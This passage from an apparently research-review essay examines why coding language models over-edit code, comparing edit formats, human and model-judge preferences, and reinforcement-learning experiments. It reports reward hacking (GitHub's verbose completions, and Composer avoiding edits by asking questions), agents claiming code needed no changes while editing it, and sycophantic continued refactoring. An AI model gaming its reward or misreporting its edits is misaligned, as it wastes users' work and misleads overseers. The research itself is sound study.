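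Neither comparison of formats measured edit size. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether the code passed its tests, whether the edit could be applied and how many tokens the model wrote. Token count is a poor guide to edit size because a model could switch formats and write fewer tokens while making exactly the same changes. On the longer tasks from *Can It Edit?*, answers that replaced whole functions averaged 547 tokens and full rewrites averaged 648, but both counts include a lot of unchanged text.

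A partial format should prevent some over-editing in long files. A model that replaces one 20-line function in a 300-line file can't accidentally alter the other 280 lines, but it can still rewrite all 20 or make separate edits elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues used short functions, where replacing the function is the same as a full rewrite, so only a format that works on single lines could make a difference there.

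A researcher could measure the effect by asking a model to fix the same planted bugs in each output format and comparing excess edit distance on the bugs it fixed in both. The copies that Cheng and colleagues trained would suit this well because they learned from the same examples and one of the benchmarks has planted bugs.

### The drop in extraneous edits in GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports that extraneous edits on code fell from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1 in internal evaluations. OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-4.1 to follow diff formats more reliably, so the drop looks like evidence that a model over-edits less once it has learned to write only what changes.

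The training on diffs clearly improved correctness. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has a benchmark that scores models separately on full rewrites ("whole") and search-and-replace blocks ("diff"). GPT-4o solved 30.7% of the exercises with full rewrites and 18.2% with search-and-replace. GPT-4.1 solved 51.6% with full rewrites and 52.9% with search-and-replace. GPT-4.1 did not show the gap that Cursor had noticed the year before, so the gap is not a fixed limit of language models.

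The drop in extraneous edits is harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't define an extraneous edit, and it doesn't say what the percentages are out of or which format the models used. GPT-4.1 also follows instructions more reliably and makes better use of long inputs, and either improvement could reduce extraneous edits. For example, if the evaluation asked the models to leave other code alone, better instruction following might explain most of the drop.

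OpenAI's models after GPT-4.1 did not all make small edits by default. When Zhu and colleagues had models return complete functions, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning had more than four times the average excess edit distance of Claude Opus 4.7. Training on diffs may reduce unnecessary changes mainly when a model is writing a diff, or OpenAI may have changed its training since GPT-4.1. The two measurements may also count quite different things.

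### Agents that don't rewrite whole files

Coding agents can be used to test the output-format explanation because many of them already use partial formats. The agents that Goel and colleagues studied edited existing files mainly by replacing text or applying a patch. Judged by the task tests, some of their code was still unneeded, about the same share as in developers' patches.

Goel and colleagues compared 14,591 code blocks edited by agents with developers' patches. Of these, 2,607, or 18%, were outside every function that the developer had touched, and about 62% of those were not needed to pass the tests. Some may be reasonable, such as part of a different but valid fix. But an agent using search-and-replace can't change a distant function through careless copying, because it has to select the passage and write a replacement. Having to write out whole files therefore can't fully explain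 over-editing, though training on whole files may still have taught the models to make such changes.

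## What people and model judges prefer in an edit

Raters can cause over-editing only if they favour larger edits and training on their choices makes a model's edits larger. Companies report that training on feedback can strongly change how a model edits, though often by making it edit less. There is little evidence that raters favour larger edits, because few studies have let people choose freely between a small and a large edit that both work.

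### Programmers comparing two repairs

Zhu and colleagues checked excess edit distance against the judgment of three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, who compared 100 pairs of working repairs. The majority picked the smaller repair as easier to review in 94.8% of decided cases and as more faithful to the original in 96.9%. All three developers agreed on 77 of the pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness.

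This result doesn't refute the rater explanation, because neither question was about which repair the developers preferred. Someone can find a one-line fix easier to review and still choose the version that also checks its inputs. The faithfulness question is nearly the same as asking which edit is smaller, so the answers mainly confirm that excess edit distance measures what it should. The three developers were also volunteers who knew the researchers and did not produce training data for any company. Paid raters may have different guidelines or spend less time on each pair.

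*PAFT* includes a similar comparison on 50 real Java bugs. Three annotators picked the more reasonable of two plausible patches, with no ties allowed. On the subset of conflicting cases, the number of characters changed predicted their choices better than the other automatic measures, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.838 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the instructions told the annotators to consider how much each patch changed unnecessarily, so we can't tell whether they would have minded unnecessary changes without that instruction.

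The two studies show that programmers can recognise surplus edits and mark them down when asked to. A company could probably get its raters to penalise over-editing by changing the question they are asked.

### Users choosing an edit for their own code

In EDIT-Bench, which comes closer to a free choice, a programmer highlights some code in an editor, types an instruction and picks one of two edits by different models. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 of these choices with the verdicts of 13 automated judges. A language model scored each pair on ten qualities, such as brevity, error handling and clarity, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much weight the programmers and each judge gave to each quality.

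Overall, the judges gave less weight than the users did to "explicitness and clarity", which Mittal and colleagues define as clear, detailed documentation and explicit code. In their example, the clearer edit has a descriptive variable name and a comment, while the less clear one has a single-letter name. The researchers conclude that users seem to treat edits as "opportunities to improve code quality", while judges focus on whether the edit makes the requested change correctly and minimally.

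This is the best available evidence that people like visible improvements in an edit, but it is indirect. Edit size is not one of the ten qualities. The researchers measured how far the two candidate edits differed from each other (nine lines at the median), not how much of the original each one changed. Users could also ask for any kind of change, and a comment on a new feature isn't over-editing. In the paper's introduction, the researchers even describe the same result differently, writing that developers expect changes "to be precise".

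A preference for clarity might not cause the most common kind of over-editing either. In one example from the paper, the user preferred the edit with more comments and less error handling, while the model judge preferred the opposite. A model trained on preferences like that user's would learn to add comments, which excess edit distance doesn't count, rather than the defensive checks that Zhu and colleagues found in most very large edits.

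Users' tastes also seem to vary a lot. On a sample of 30 pairs, most annotators in a separate group agreed with the user's choice only 66.7% of the time. Any general preference for larger edits may therefore be mild, although the Bradley-Terry calculation shows that training can amplify even a mild preference.

#### Reward models can have tastes of their own

Two of the 13 judges were reward models. On edits, they agreed with the users 47.0% and 45.8% of the time, which is no better than chance. A model trained against either of them would learn what the reward model scores highly more than what users prefer.

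One of the two, fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2B, gave more weight than users did to handling data types and errors carefully. The difference between its coefficient and the users' was 0.379. If users were indifferent to this quality and two edits were otherwise equal, the reward model would prefer the more careful one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.379) ≈ 59%

A preference like that could teach a model to add defensive checks, even though the users did not share it. However, both reward models are small and open, with about 0.4 and 2 billion parameters. Companies don't publish the reward models they use for their leading models, and those reward models are probably better.

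### Length and surface features in model judges

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as the rater. Studies of text have often found that such judges prefer longer answers, but the preference isn't universal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one had been expanded with filler. The task was not specific to code. A positive score means that the judge favoured the longer answer:

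| Judge | Verbosity bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Training on model judges could therefore encourage or discourage length, depending on the judge. But the judges' preferences don't clearly explain the size of each company's edits in the test on short functions. Claude preferred short answers and Claude models made small edits, but GPT-4o was nearly neutral about length and OpenAI's models made the largest edits. Outsiders also don't know which judges each company uses in training.

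Judges of code respond to surface features as well. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed the appearance of programs in five languages without changing what they did. Judges were more favourable when variable names were longer. The effect appeared with names of only two characters and grew with length. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to rename variables that nobody asked it to touch. The judges assessed finished programs, though, with no original for comparison, so they had no reason to penalise a new name.

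*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested model judges on code repair, code generation and test generation. The judges compared pairs of candidates, one better than the other. The researchers added cues to the judge's prompt, including one about verbosity, without changing the code. Cues raised accuracy when they favoured the better candidate and lowered it when they favoured the worse one. The largest shift for a GPT-based judge was on test generation, where a distracting cue cut accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. These judges are evidently easy to sway, but the experiment did not vary the length of the code, so it can't show whether they prefer larger repairs.

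In chat-based coding, Mittal and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer explanations of code, while people favoured shorter ones. This finding, too, concerns the text around the code. Kadam notes that length bias matters when model judges score readability. This is another reason not to treat a judge's approval as evidence that an edit was needed.

The missing measurement would be fairly cheap because Zhu and colleagues already have 8,195 working repairs by five models to the same set of broken functions, which should include many pairs of one small and one large edit. Researchers could ask paid raters and model judges which repair in each pair they prefer overall, showing some of them the finished functions and others a diff. If raters chose the larger edit only when they saw finished functions, their choice would be due more to not seeing what changed than to a considered preference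 for larger edits.

### Agents that keep refactoring when asked

*Your Wish Is My Commit* studies a related behavior, continuing to edit code that no longer needs it. The researchers ran three GPT models in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code on 60 Java programs. Fifty were short reference solutions to standard algorithm problems, and ten were highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring ten times in a row and was told not to say what to change or why. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns (15%).

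On the algorithm problems, every model changed several times the length of the original program before it first declined to edit:

| Model | Average first turn without an edit | Lines changed before then, relative to program length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2× |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5× |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5× |
| GPT-5.4 | never stopped | 31.0× |

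Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, but by then it had changed about as much code as GPT-5.5 had, in roughly a third as many turns. When the requests continued, it resumed and changed another 6.7 times the program's original length. On the much longer student projects, each of the five models changed less than the program's length before stopping.

Some of this editing was useful, since measures of complexity and code smells (patterns that suggest poor design) improved sharply after the first turn. The programs were therefore not as clean as the design assumes. Later turns brought little further improvement and made the classes more dependent on one another, so there is a good case that the agents should have stopped from about the second turn onwards. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after the refactoring.

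#### Sycophancy or obedience

The researchers interpret the behaviour as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In text, a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers think RLHF is the likely source.

The experiment can't distinguish sycophancy from obedience. The simulated user gave an order ten times, and an agent that doesn't seek approval might still carry it out each time because its job is to follow instructions. Another experiment in the same study is consistent with obedience. When a simulated expert gave concrete directions for refactoring, the agents changed more code before stopping, as obedient agents should when they have more instructions to act on. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly found that agents left working code alone more often when the prompt presented that as an acceptable result.

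An experiment could separate sycophancy from instruction-following by keeping the instruction the same and changing the user's opinion. In half the runs, the user would say the code still looks messy, and in the other half that it already looks excellent. Sycophantic agents should edit much more in the first case, while agents that only follow instructions should edit about equally in both, provided the opinion tells them nothing new about the code.

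The study's best evidence that agents edit for reasons beyond obedience is that they sometimes edited the code while saying that it needed no changes. The reported rate for Opus 4.8 reached 71.7% on the student projects. But the researchers found these statements with a keyword search, which can't distinguish a real contradiction from a false match. An agent that wrote "the structure is already good, so I only tidied the names" might trigger the search without contradicting itself. The search's reported precision implies that it flagged about 597 turns, including 167 in which the agent did edit. The researchers count those 167 turns as errors when they evaluate the search and as contradictions when they evaluate the agents. Somebody would have to read the 167 replies to find out how many were real contradictions.

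Even if the agents were sycophantic, that alone would not explain why a model rewrites a function when asked for a one-line fix, because a sycophantic model should make the small change the user requested. Sycophancy would explain the rewrite only if training had also taught the model that people like extras, and the claim that raters prefer them still lacks good evidence. The study also tested only finished models, so we can't tell from it whether preference training made them more compliant.

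Making small edits in one kind of task also doesn't seem to guarantee small edits in another. Claude Opus 4.7 made some of the smallest edits when fixing planted bugs, but when its successor was asked to refactor a short program, its changes totaled more than nine times the program's length. The two studies used different versions and different software, but the contrast suggests that the size of an edit depends a great deal on the request.

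### What companies report about training on feedback

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". OpenAI reports that codex-1 consistently produced cleaner patches than o3, the model it was based on.

If that is accurate, training towards human preferences reduced over-editing in this case. But OpenAI doesn't define "cleaner", gives no measurements and doesn't explain how it built the preferences into the reward. The same training also taught codex-1 to follow instructions precisely and to run tests until they passed, so the preferences may not have caused the improvement. The improvement also may not have lasted, since a later model in the line, GPT-5.1-Codex, had low edit precision on the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

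#### The choice of metric can reverse the effect

In code completion, where a model continues what the programmer is typing, the same users can push a model towards short or long output depending on which measure the developer optimises. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise also for the number of characters that users accepted and kept.

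Suppose users accept a 20-character suggestion 40% of the time and a 100-character one 20% of the time, and keep everything they accept. The short suggestion has twice the acceptance rate, but the long one yields more retained characters on average (0.2 × 100 = 20, compared with 0.4 × 20 = 8), so which one scores better depends on the metric.

GitHub also reports that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions with too many comments. The company called this reward hacking and began to penalise unnecessary commentary. Here training produced unwanted additions, but in completion rather than editing, and GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused them. GitHub rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the case can't show that users liked long completions.

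#### Feedback that made models edit less often

Cursor trained its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next change, on whether users accepted its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, then

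average reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. After training with a more complicated reward that also accounted for the size of suggestions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. With the simpler reward, size matters only if it affects whether users accept the suggestion, much as size matters to a test-passing reward only if it affects the pass rate.

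GitHub had a similar result with its own next-edit model. After users complained of too many suggestions, the company made the model suggest changes less often, partly by training it on more examples in which the right response was no edit. Compared with the previous version, the May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. But other users wanted a more assertive model, and GitHub concluded that there is "no universal preference".

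The account closest to instructed editing is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, in which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer, Cursor's coding agent. They turned users' reactions into rewards and released an updated model as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

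At one point during this training, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and the team warns that it would have dropped sharply if they hadn't changed the reward. Training on user feedback can thus have a large effect on editing, but here it led to fewer edits, the opposite of what the rater explanation predicts.

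An agent that edits less often could still rewrite the whole function whenever it does edit, and ask more questions the rest of the time. Edits also may not have become smaller just because more of them remained in the code. Users may delete a surplus block that annoys them, but they may also keep one they never noticed. Cursor could use its own logs to check whether edits became smaller, by comparing the size of Composer's edits on similar requests before and after an update.

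## Training experiments that change the reward

To find out whether rewarding a model for passing tests makes its edits larger, researchers have to measure the same model before and after that training, with the same prompt and the same bugs. Ke and colleagues did this with small open models and found that edits grew much larger. Zhan and colleagues did it with newer models and got results that depend on the measure. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training a model to make small edits, but their experiment with a reward for passing tests has no matching measurement of the model before training.

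### Four ways to teach small edits

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. They trained copies of it on 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each, using four methods:

- supervised training on the minimal fixes
- rejection-sampled training, in which the model writes eight repairs of each program and then learns to imitate the three smallest that pass
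- preference optimization, in which the model learns to favour the smallest of its passing repairs over the largest
- reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each program and a reward that depends partly on edit size

They tested each copy on the kinds of bug used in training and on a second list of 20 kinds, such as replacing `break` with `continue`. The second list is not entirely new, since swapping `min` and `max` is on both. The last column shows the change in score on LiveCodeBench, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

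| Training | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled | 0.782 | 0.100 | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference optimization | 0.752 | 0.021 | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.046 | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

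Supervised training mostly taught the model to reverse the bugs it had seen. The model still repaired only 46% of programs with new bugs, and its edits were measured only on those programs, so their small size means little. The other three methods had similar pass rates on new bugs, and reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits of the three.

The reward in the reinforcement-learning run was

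reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05. One with an excess of 0.3 gets −0.2, the same as a failure. Above 0.3 the reward is lower still, so a model gets a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a correct one that rewrites most of the function.

A reward that penalizes edit size should shrink edits whatever made them large, so the fact that they shrank is unsurprising and is little evidence about the original cause.

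Preference optimization has the same limitation when used as evidence about raters. In a version of the experiment with exactly one bug per program, it cut average excess from 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate fell from 0.745 to 0.640. Training on comparisons that favour the smaller of two working edits can therefore shrink edits considerably, as the rater explanation predicts. Training another copy of the model on the same pairs with the preferences reversed would be more informative, because it would show how readily a preference for larger edits produces over-editing.

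### A reward for passing tests alone

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward removed. These results are for the new kinds of bug:

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| Both | 0.782 | 0.050 |

The model trained only to pass tests made edits with an excess of 0.19, nearly four times that of the model trained on both rewards. This does not show that the test-passing reward causes over-editing, because the comparison leaves out the untrained model. Training on tests made the edits larger only if the untrained model's excess on these bugs was below 0.19. If it was 0.19, the training did not change their size, and if it was higher, the training made them smaller.

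An earlier blog post by the same researchers gives an excess of 0.169 for the untrained model, which would suggest a small increase from training. But they measured that figure with a preservation instruction in the prompt and tested the trained models without one. Across the 50 settings in their main test, the instruction cut average excess by about a third. If it had a similar effect here, the untrained model's excess would have been about 0.25 without it, and the test-passing reward would have reduced over-editing. That estimate is rough, but a baseline measured without the instruction could reverse the conclusion.

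The one-bug experiment includes an untrained model, tested under the same conditions as the trained ones. But it has no run that rewards only passing tests, so it can't show how that reward alone changes a model's edits.

The pass rates are another reason for caution. The model trained only to pass tests passed fewer of them (0.735) than the model trained only to keep edits small (0.775), the opposite of what one would expect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high pass rate of the edit-size reward to how they built the data. The smallest possible edit reverses the bug, so training toward it also leads to a correct program. The low pass rate of the test-passing run suggests that it may not have taught the model much, in which case the model's excess of 0.189 could be close to its value before training.

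### A preference or a missing skill

Models might over-edit because they can't find small fixes or because they tend not to choose them. To see how much of the model has to change, Zhu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many parameters LoRA adds.

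| LoRA rank | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.805 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 0.797 | 0.051 |
| All parameters trained | 0.782 | 0.050 |

A rank-64 adapter did about as well as retraining the whole model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new coding skill. This is plausible, particularly since one sentence in the prompt can also shrink edits without training. But small adapters can learn some skills too, so this result is only suggestive. It also can't show where the preference came from, because instruction tuning, raters and rewards for passing tests could each have produced it.

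The preference for smaller edits carried over to real bugs in another language. After reinforcement learning with the edit-size term on Python programs, the four-billion-parameter model's average excess on single-method Java bugs from Defects4J fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and a 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Pass rates barely changed, but they were low, at about 7% and 15%, so these averages come from few repairs. Zhu and colleagues did not try these bugs with the model trained on tests alone.

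### A matched comparison in which edits grew

Ke and colleagues provide the before-and-after measurement that Zhu and colleagues lack. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. For Python, they had the model insert bugs into solutions to 2,869 LeetCode tasks, which gave 10,242 broken programs. The same procedure gave 11,200 for Verilog, the chip-description language. The prompt asked the model to fix the code and didn't mention keeping any of it.

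They tested the Python models on the 164 hand-made bugs in HumanEvalFix and the Verilog models on 352 broken designs. Besides the pass rate, they recorded how often a repair passed while changing no more lines than the reference fix, after removing comments and differences in formatting. Dividing that figure by the pass rate gives the share of working repairs that were minimal:

| Model and language | Pass rate, before → after | Passed with a minimal edit | Minimal share of working repairs |
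|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7 billion, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

The share fell in all four cases. Training may have let the models solve harder bugs, which are more difficult to fix with a small edit. That could explain the smaller model's result in Python, because it solved many more programs after training and made about as many minimal repairs as before. It can't explain the other three results, where minimal repairs also fell as a share of all attempts. There, the models must have stopped making minimal repairs in some cases where they had made them before.

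Reinforcement learning on repair tasks doesn't have to cause unnecessary rewriting. Ke and colleagues trained further copies of the models with the same data, number of steps and settings, but added a small penalty for large edits. The 7-billion-parameter model then passed with a minimal edit 81.6% of the time in Python and 68.1% in Verilog. Its pass rates were slightly higher than after training on correctness alone.

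This is the best available evidence that a test-passing reward can make edits larger. The two-option calculation also predicts this result if broad edits passed more often than small ones during training. Ke and colleagues don't report pass rates by edit size, so that condition is an inference.

The test across languages suggests that the models learned a general habit of making broad edits. After training on Python alone, the larger model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its rate of minimal repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. If it had learned to make broad edits only where they help, it would not have started making them in Verilog, where its pass rate fell. The model may also have lost some of its knowledge of Verilog, which would explain part of the drop in both figures.

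#### Why such a small penalty had such a large effect

The penalty that Ke and colleagues added could take at most 5% off the reward for a working repair. It applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a bug passed, which means at least seven of the eight. One might conclude that the pull towards large edits was weak, since so little was enough to overcome it. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

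rescaled reward = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If all eight attempts pass, four with small edits and four with large ones, the rewards after the penalty are about 0.987 for the small edits and 0.963 for the large ones. The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.012, so the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. A group with four passes and four failures, scored 1 and 0, also gives +1 and −1. The difference of about 0.02 between small and large edits therefore counts as much as the difference between passing and failing in the second group.

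Without the penalty, all eight attempts earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The test-passing reward can therefore push the model towards broad edits only through bugs that the model repairs in some attempts but not others. Edits on the easy bugs could still change, because a habit that earns more reward on harder bugs can spread to easier ones.

### Mixed results with newer models

Zhan and colleagues asked directly whether the test-passing reward is to blame. They trained three newer Qwen models on 5,274 programs from the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* collection and tested them on 1,205 others, built from different problems. The prompt told the models to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution, during both training and testing. After training with GRPO on tests alone, the results were:

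| Model size | Pass rate, before → after | Edit precision | Average lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 |
| 9 billion | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| 27 billion | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 |

Edit precision fell at every model size, which supports the reward explanation. The fall probably understates the change, because failed fixes receive no credit, so the higher pass rates should have raised precision. But the two smaller models edited fewer lines after training, and the largest edited only slightly more.

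Both results can be right. A few complete rewrites can greatly raise the average number of edited lines. Precision is a share, so it falls sharply when a one-line edit grows to three lines. Training might have made very large rewrites rarer while adding a line or two to many small repairs.

Chance could also explain part of the drop in precision. Elsewhere in the study, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward had a precision of 33.4% instead of 30.0%, which would make the drop less than half as large.

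Zhan and colleagues put more emphasis on what happened during training. The smallest model's average edit on the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. Edit size and pass rate rose and fell together for about the first 150 steps, and edits kept growing in bursts after the pass rate had levelled off. These figures are hard to reconcile with the test results, where the same model averaged 15.3 lines before training, so the two averages probably measure different things. The test results deserve more weight because they compare the model's edits to identical programs before and after training.

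#### Whether large edits passed more often

Zhan and colleagues also roughly measured the quantity that matters in the two-option calculation. Before any training, they had the two smaller models attempt each training program 16 times and checked whether an edit's size was related to whether it passed. Smaller edits passed slightly more often, with average correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 between smallness and passing.

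A test-passing reward should therefore have pushed these models weakly towards smaller edits, at least at the start. That fits the drop in edited lines on the test programs, but not the increase on the training programs. The relation between edit size and passing tests may have changed as the models improved, and repeating the measurement at several points during training would show whether it did.

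Edits may have grown so much more clearly in the study by Ke and colleagues because the prompts did not tell the models to keep edits small. The models also had much less room to reason before answering, which may have made faults harder to find and rewriting more worthwhile. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has varied the prompt or the room for reasoning while holding the reward fixed.

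#### Longer reasoning did not mean larger edits

GRPO can lengthen a model's responses, and longer reasoning might lead to longer code. The runs by Zhan and colleagues are evidence against this explanation of over-editing. Besides the copies trained on tests alone, they trained others on a reward that also depends on how many of the edited lines the fix needed. Under both rewards, the 9-billion-parameter model learned to reason up to its limit of 4,096 tokens on nearly every program. It edited 11.9 lines on average after training on tests alone, but 3.0 after training on the other reward.

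Another variant made edits smaller without penalizing extra lines. One third of its reward depended on the share of planted bugs the model fixed, with each bug checked separately. The smallest model's edits averaged 3.8 lines, compared with 13.8 under the reward for tests alone, and its pass rate was slightly higher. A complete rewrite probably scores badly on this check because it's hard to match parts of the new program to individual bugs. So a reward for correctness can favour small edits if it depends on each fix separately, not only on the results of running the finished program.

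### Learning that every program has a bug

A test-passing reward may also teach a model to change code that works. Zhan and colleagues gave their models 1,512 correct programs and used the usual prompt, telling them the code needed debugging. Before training, the models returned between 31% and 37% of the programs unchanged. After training with only the test-passing reward, the smallest model returned 19% unchanged, the middle one 31% and the largest 27%.

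Every program in the training set contained a bug, so models never earned a reward for leaving code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues had suggested that this leads coding agents to make unnecessary edits. To test this explanation, Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the training set and continued to reward models for passing tests on the broken ones. The two models trained this way left 74% and 72% of correct programs unchanged.

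Adding the correct programs also shortened the models' edits to broken code. The smaller model's average edit dropped from 13.8 to 3.8 lines and the larger model's from 11.9 to 5.9, though both passed somewhat fewer tests. This suggests that the habit of always finding something to change contributes to over-editing on broken programs too. However, the reward on the correct programs also fell with each changed line, so the models may have learned to keep all edits small from that penalty rather than from seeing that some programs have no bugs.

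### Before and after in real repositories

In the one direct comparison on real repositories, training on tests alone made patches smaller. Zhan and colleagues ran their largest model in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Its successful patches changed 62% more lines than the developers' patches before training and 47% more after. The share of tasks it solved rose from 67.9% to 69.5%.

Changes in raw patch size after reinforcement learning are hard to interpret, because patch size depends heavily on tests and leftover files, and the training can change how many of those an agent creates. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on software tasks. On the SWE-bench Pro V2 benchmark, the trained version created a test or scratch file in 32.6% of attempts, up from 14.3%. It also ran the tests after its last code change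 more often (91.9%, up from 83.9%).

After training on tests alone, the largest model was also slightly more likely to break working code. When Zhan and colleagues applied the developer's fix before the agent started, so that no edit was needed, the model broke 13.1% of the repositories, compared with 11.0% before training. On real bugs, however, its patches became closer in size to developers' patches.

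Trends across commercial models can't show whether the reward causes the extra code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* reports that models' patches have been getting longer, and its two judging models labelled 20% to 30% of the oversized patches as overly defensive. Reinforcement learning on tests became standard at about the same time, which fits the reward explanation, but companies also changed their data, their raters and the length of the tasks they trained for. The −0.59 correlation between success and necessary code on DeepSWE is inconclusive for the same reason.

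### Over-editing without this reward

The models in these experiments already over-edited before the experiments began. Before Ke and colleagues applied any reward, about 30% of the larger model's working Python repairs and 36% of its working Verilog repairs were bigger than the reference fix. Zhan and colleagues' smallest model was editing 15 lines per program before they trained it, so their own training run can't have caused those edits, though they call the test-passing reward "the root cause" of over-editing. An earlier run by the models' developer might have caused them, since these models had already been through several stages of training.

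Results from an older model give some evidence that models can over-edit without a test-passing reward. In *Less is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 52,000 pairs of a failing program and a later, passing version by the same person. They tested CodeLlama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, before test-passing rewards were in wide use. Lines from the original program made up 55.0% of the code it returned. Fine-tuning the model on people's own fixes, without reinforcement learning, raised the share of programs it repaired from 10.7% to 28.1% but lowered the share of preserved lines to 51.2%.

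The drop is small and could have other explanations. A model that changes very little can preserve most of the code even when its repair fails, so the untuned CodeLlama's 55.0% may partly reflect failed repairs. *PAFT* measured only repairs that passed and found that fine-tuning on small repairs had the opposite effect.

Dai and colleagues attribute rewriting to training on material such as pairs of questions and complete solutions, a version of the whole-file explanation, but they don't test this directly. They did add a stage of preference training meant to favour smaller changes, but the share of preserved lines barely moved, from 56.8% without it to 57.2% with it. In their pairs, the preferred program was correct, while the rejected one was both incorrect and more heavily changed, so the model could learn to tell them apart without considering edit size. Zhu and colleagues used pairs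 in which both programs passed the tests, and chose the preferred one by edit size alone. That may be why their preference training shrank edits so much more.

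## Comparisons across code authors and kinds of text

Researchers can also look for causes by giving the same model different code or text to edit. If a model makes larger edits to code in an unfamiliar style, the size of its edits depends on the existing code as well as on its training. If it also makes needless changes to an essay, which has no tests to pass, a test-passing reward is unlikely to be the only cause.

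### Code that another model wrote

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, tested whether models edit more when a different model wrote the code. They started from functions that developers had changed in public Rust projects. Five models each wrote a version of each original function from a description, then revised it until it passed the tests or they ran out of attempts. The researchers discarded versions that closely resembled the developer's code, because a model might have memorized it. Every model then tried to make the developer's change to every remaining version, including its own.

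The researchers counted the characters each editor changed, ignoring comments and formatting, and rescaled the counts within each task:

score = (this editor's change − smallest change) ÷ (largest change − smallest change)

The smallest of the five edits scores 0 and the largest scores 1. The last column of the table is the plain average of an editor's scores on the other four models' code:

| Editor | Score on its own code | Score on other models' code |
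|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The four open models scored lower on their own code than on another author's in 14 of 16 comparisons. Seven of the 16 differences were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Haiku 4.5, the only commercial model, did not show this pattern.

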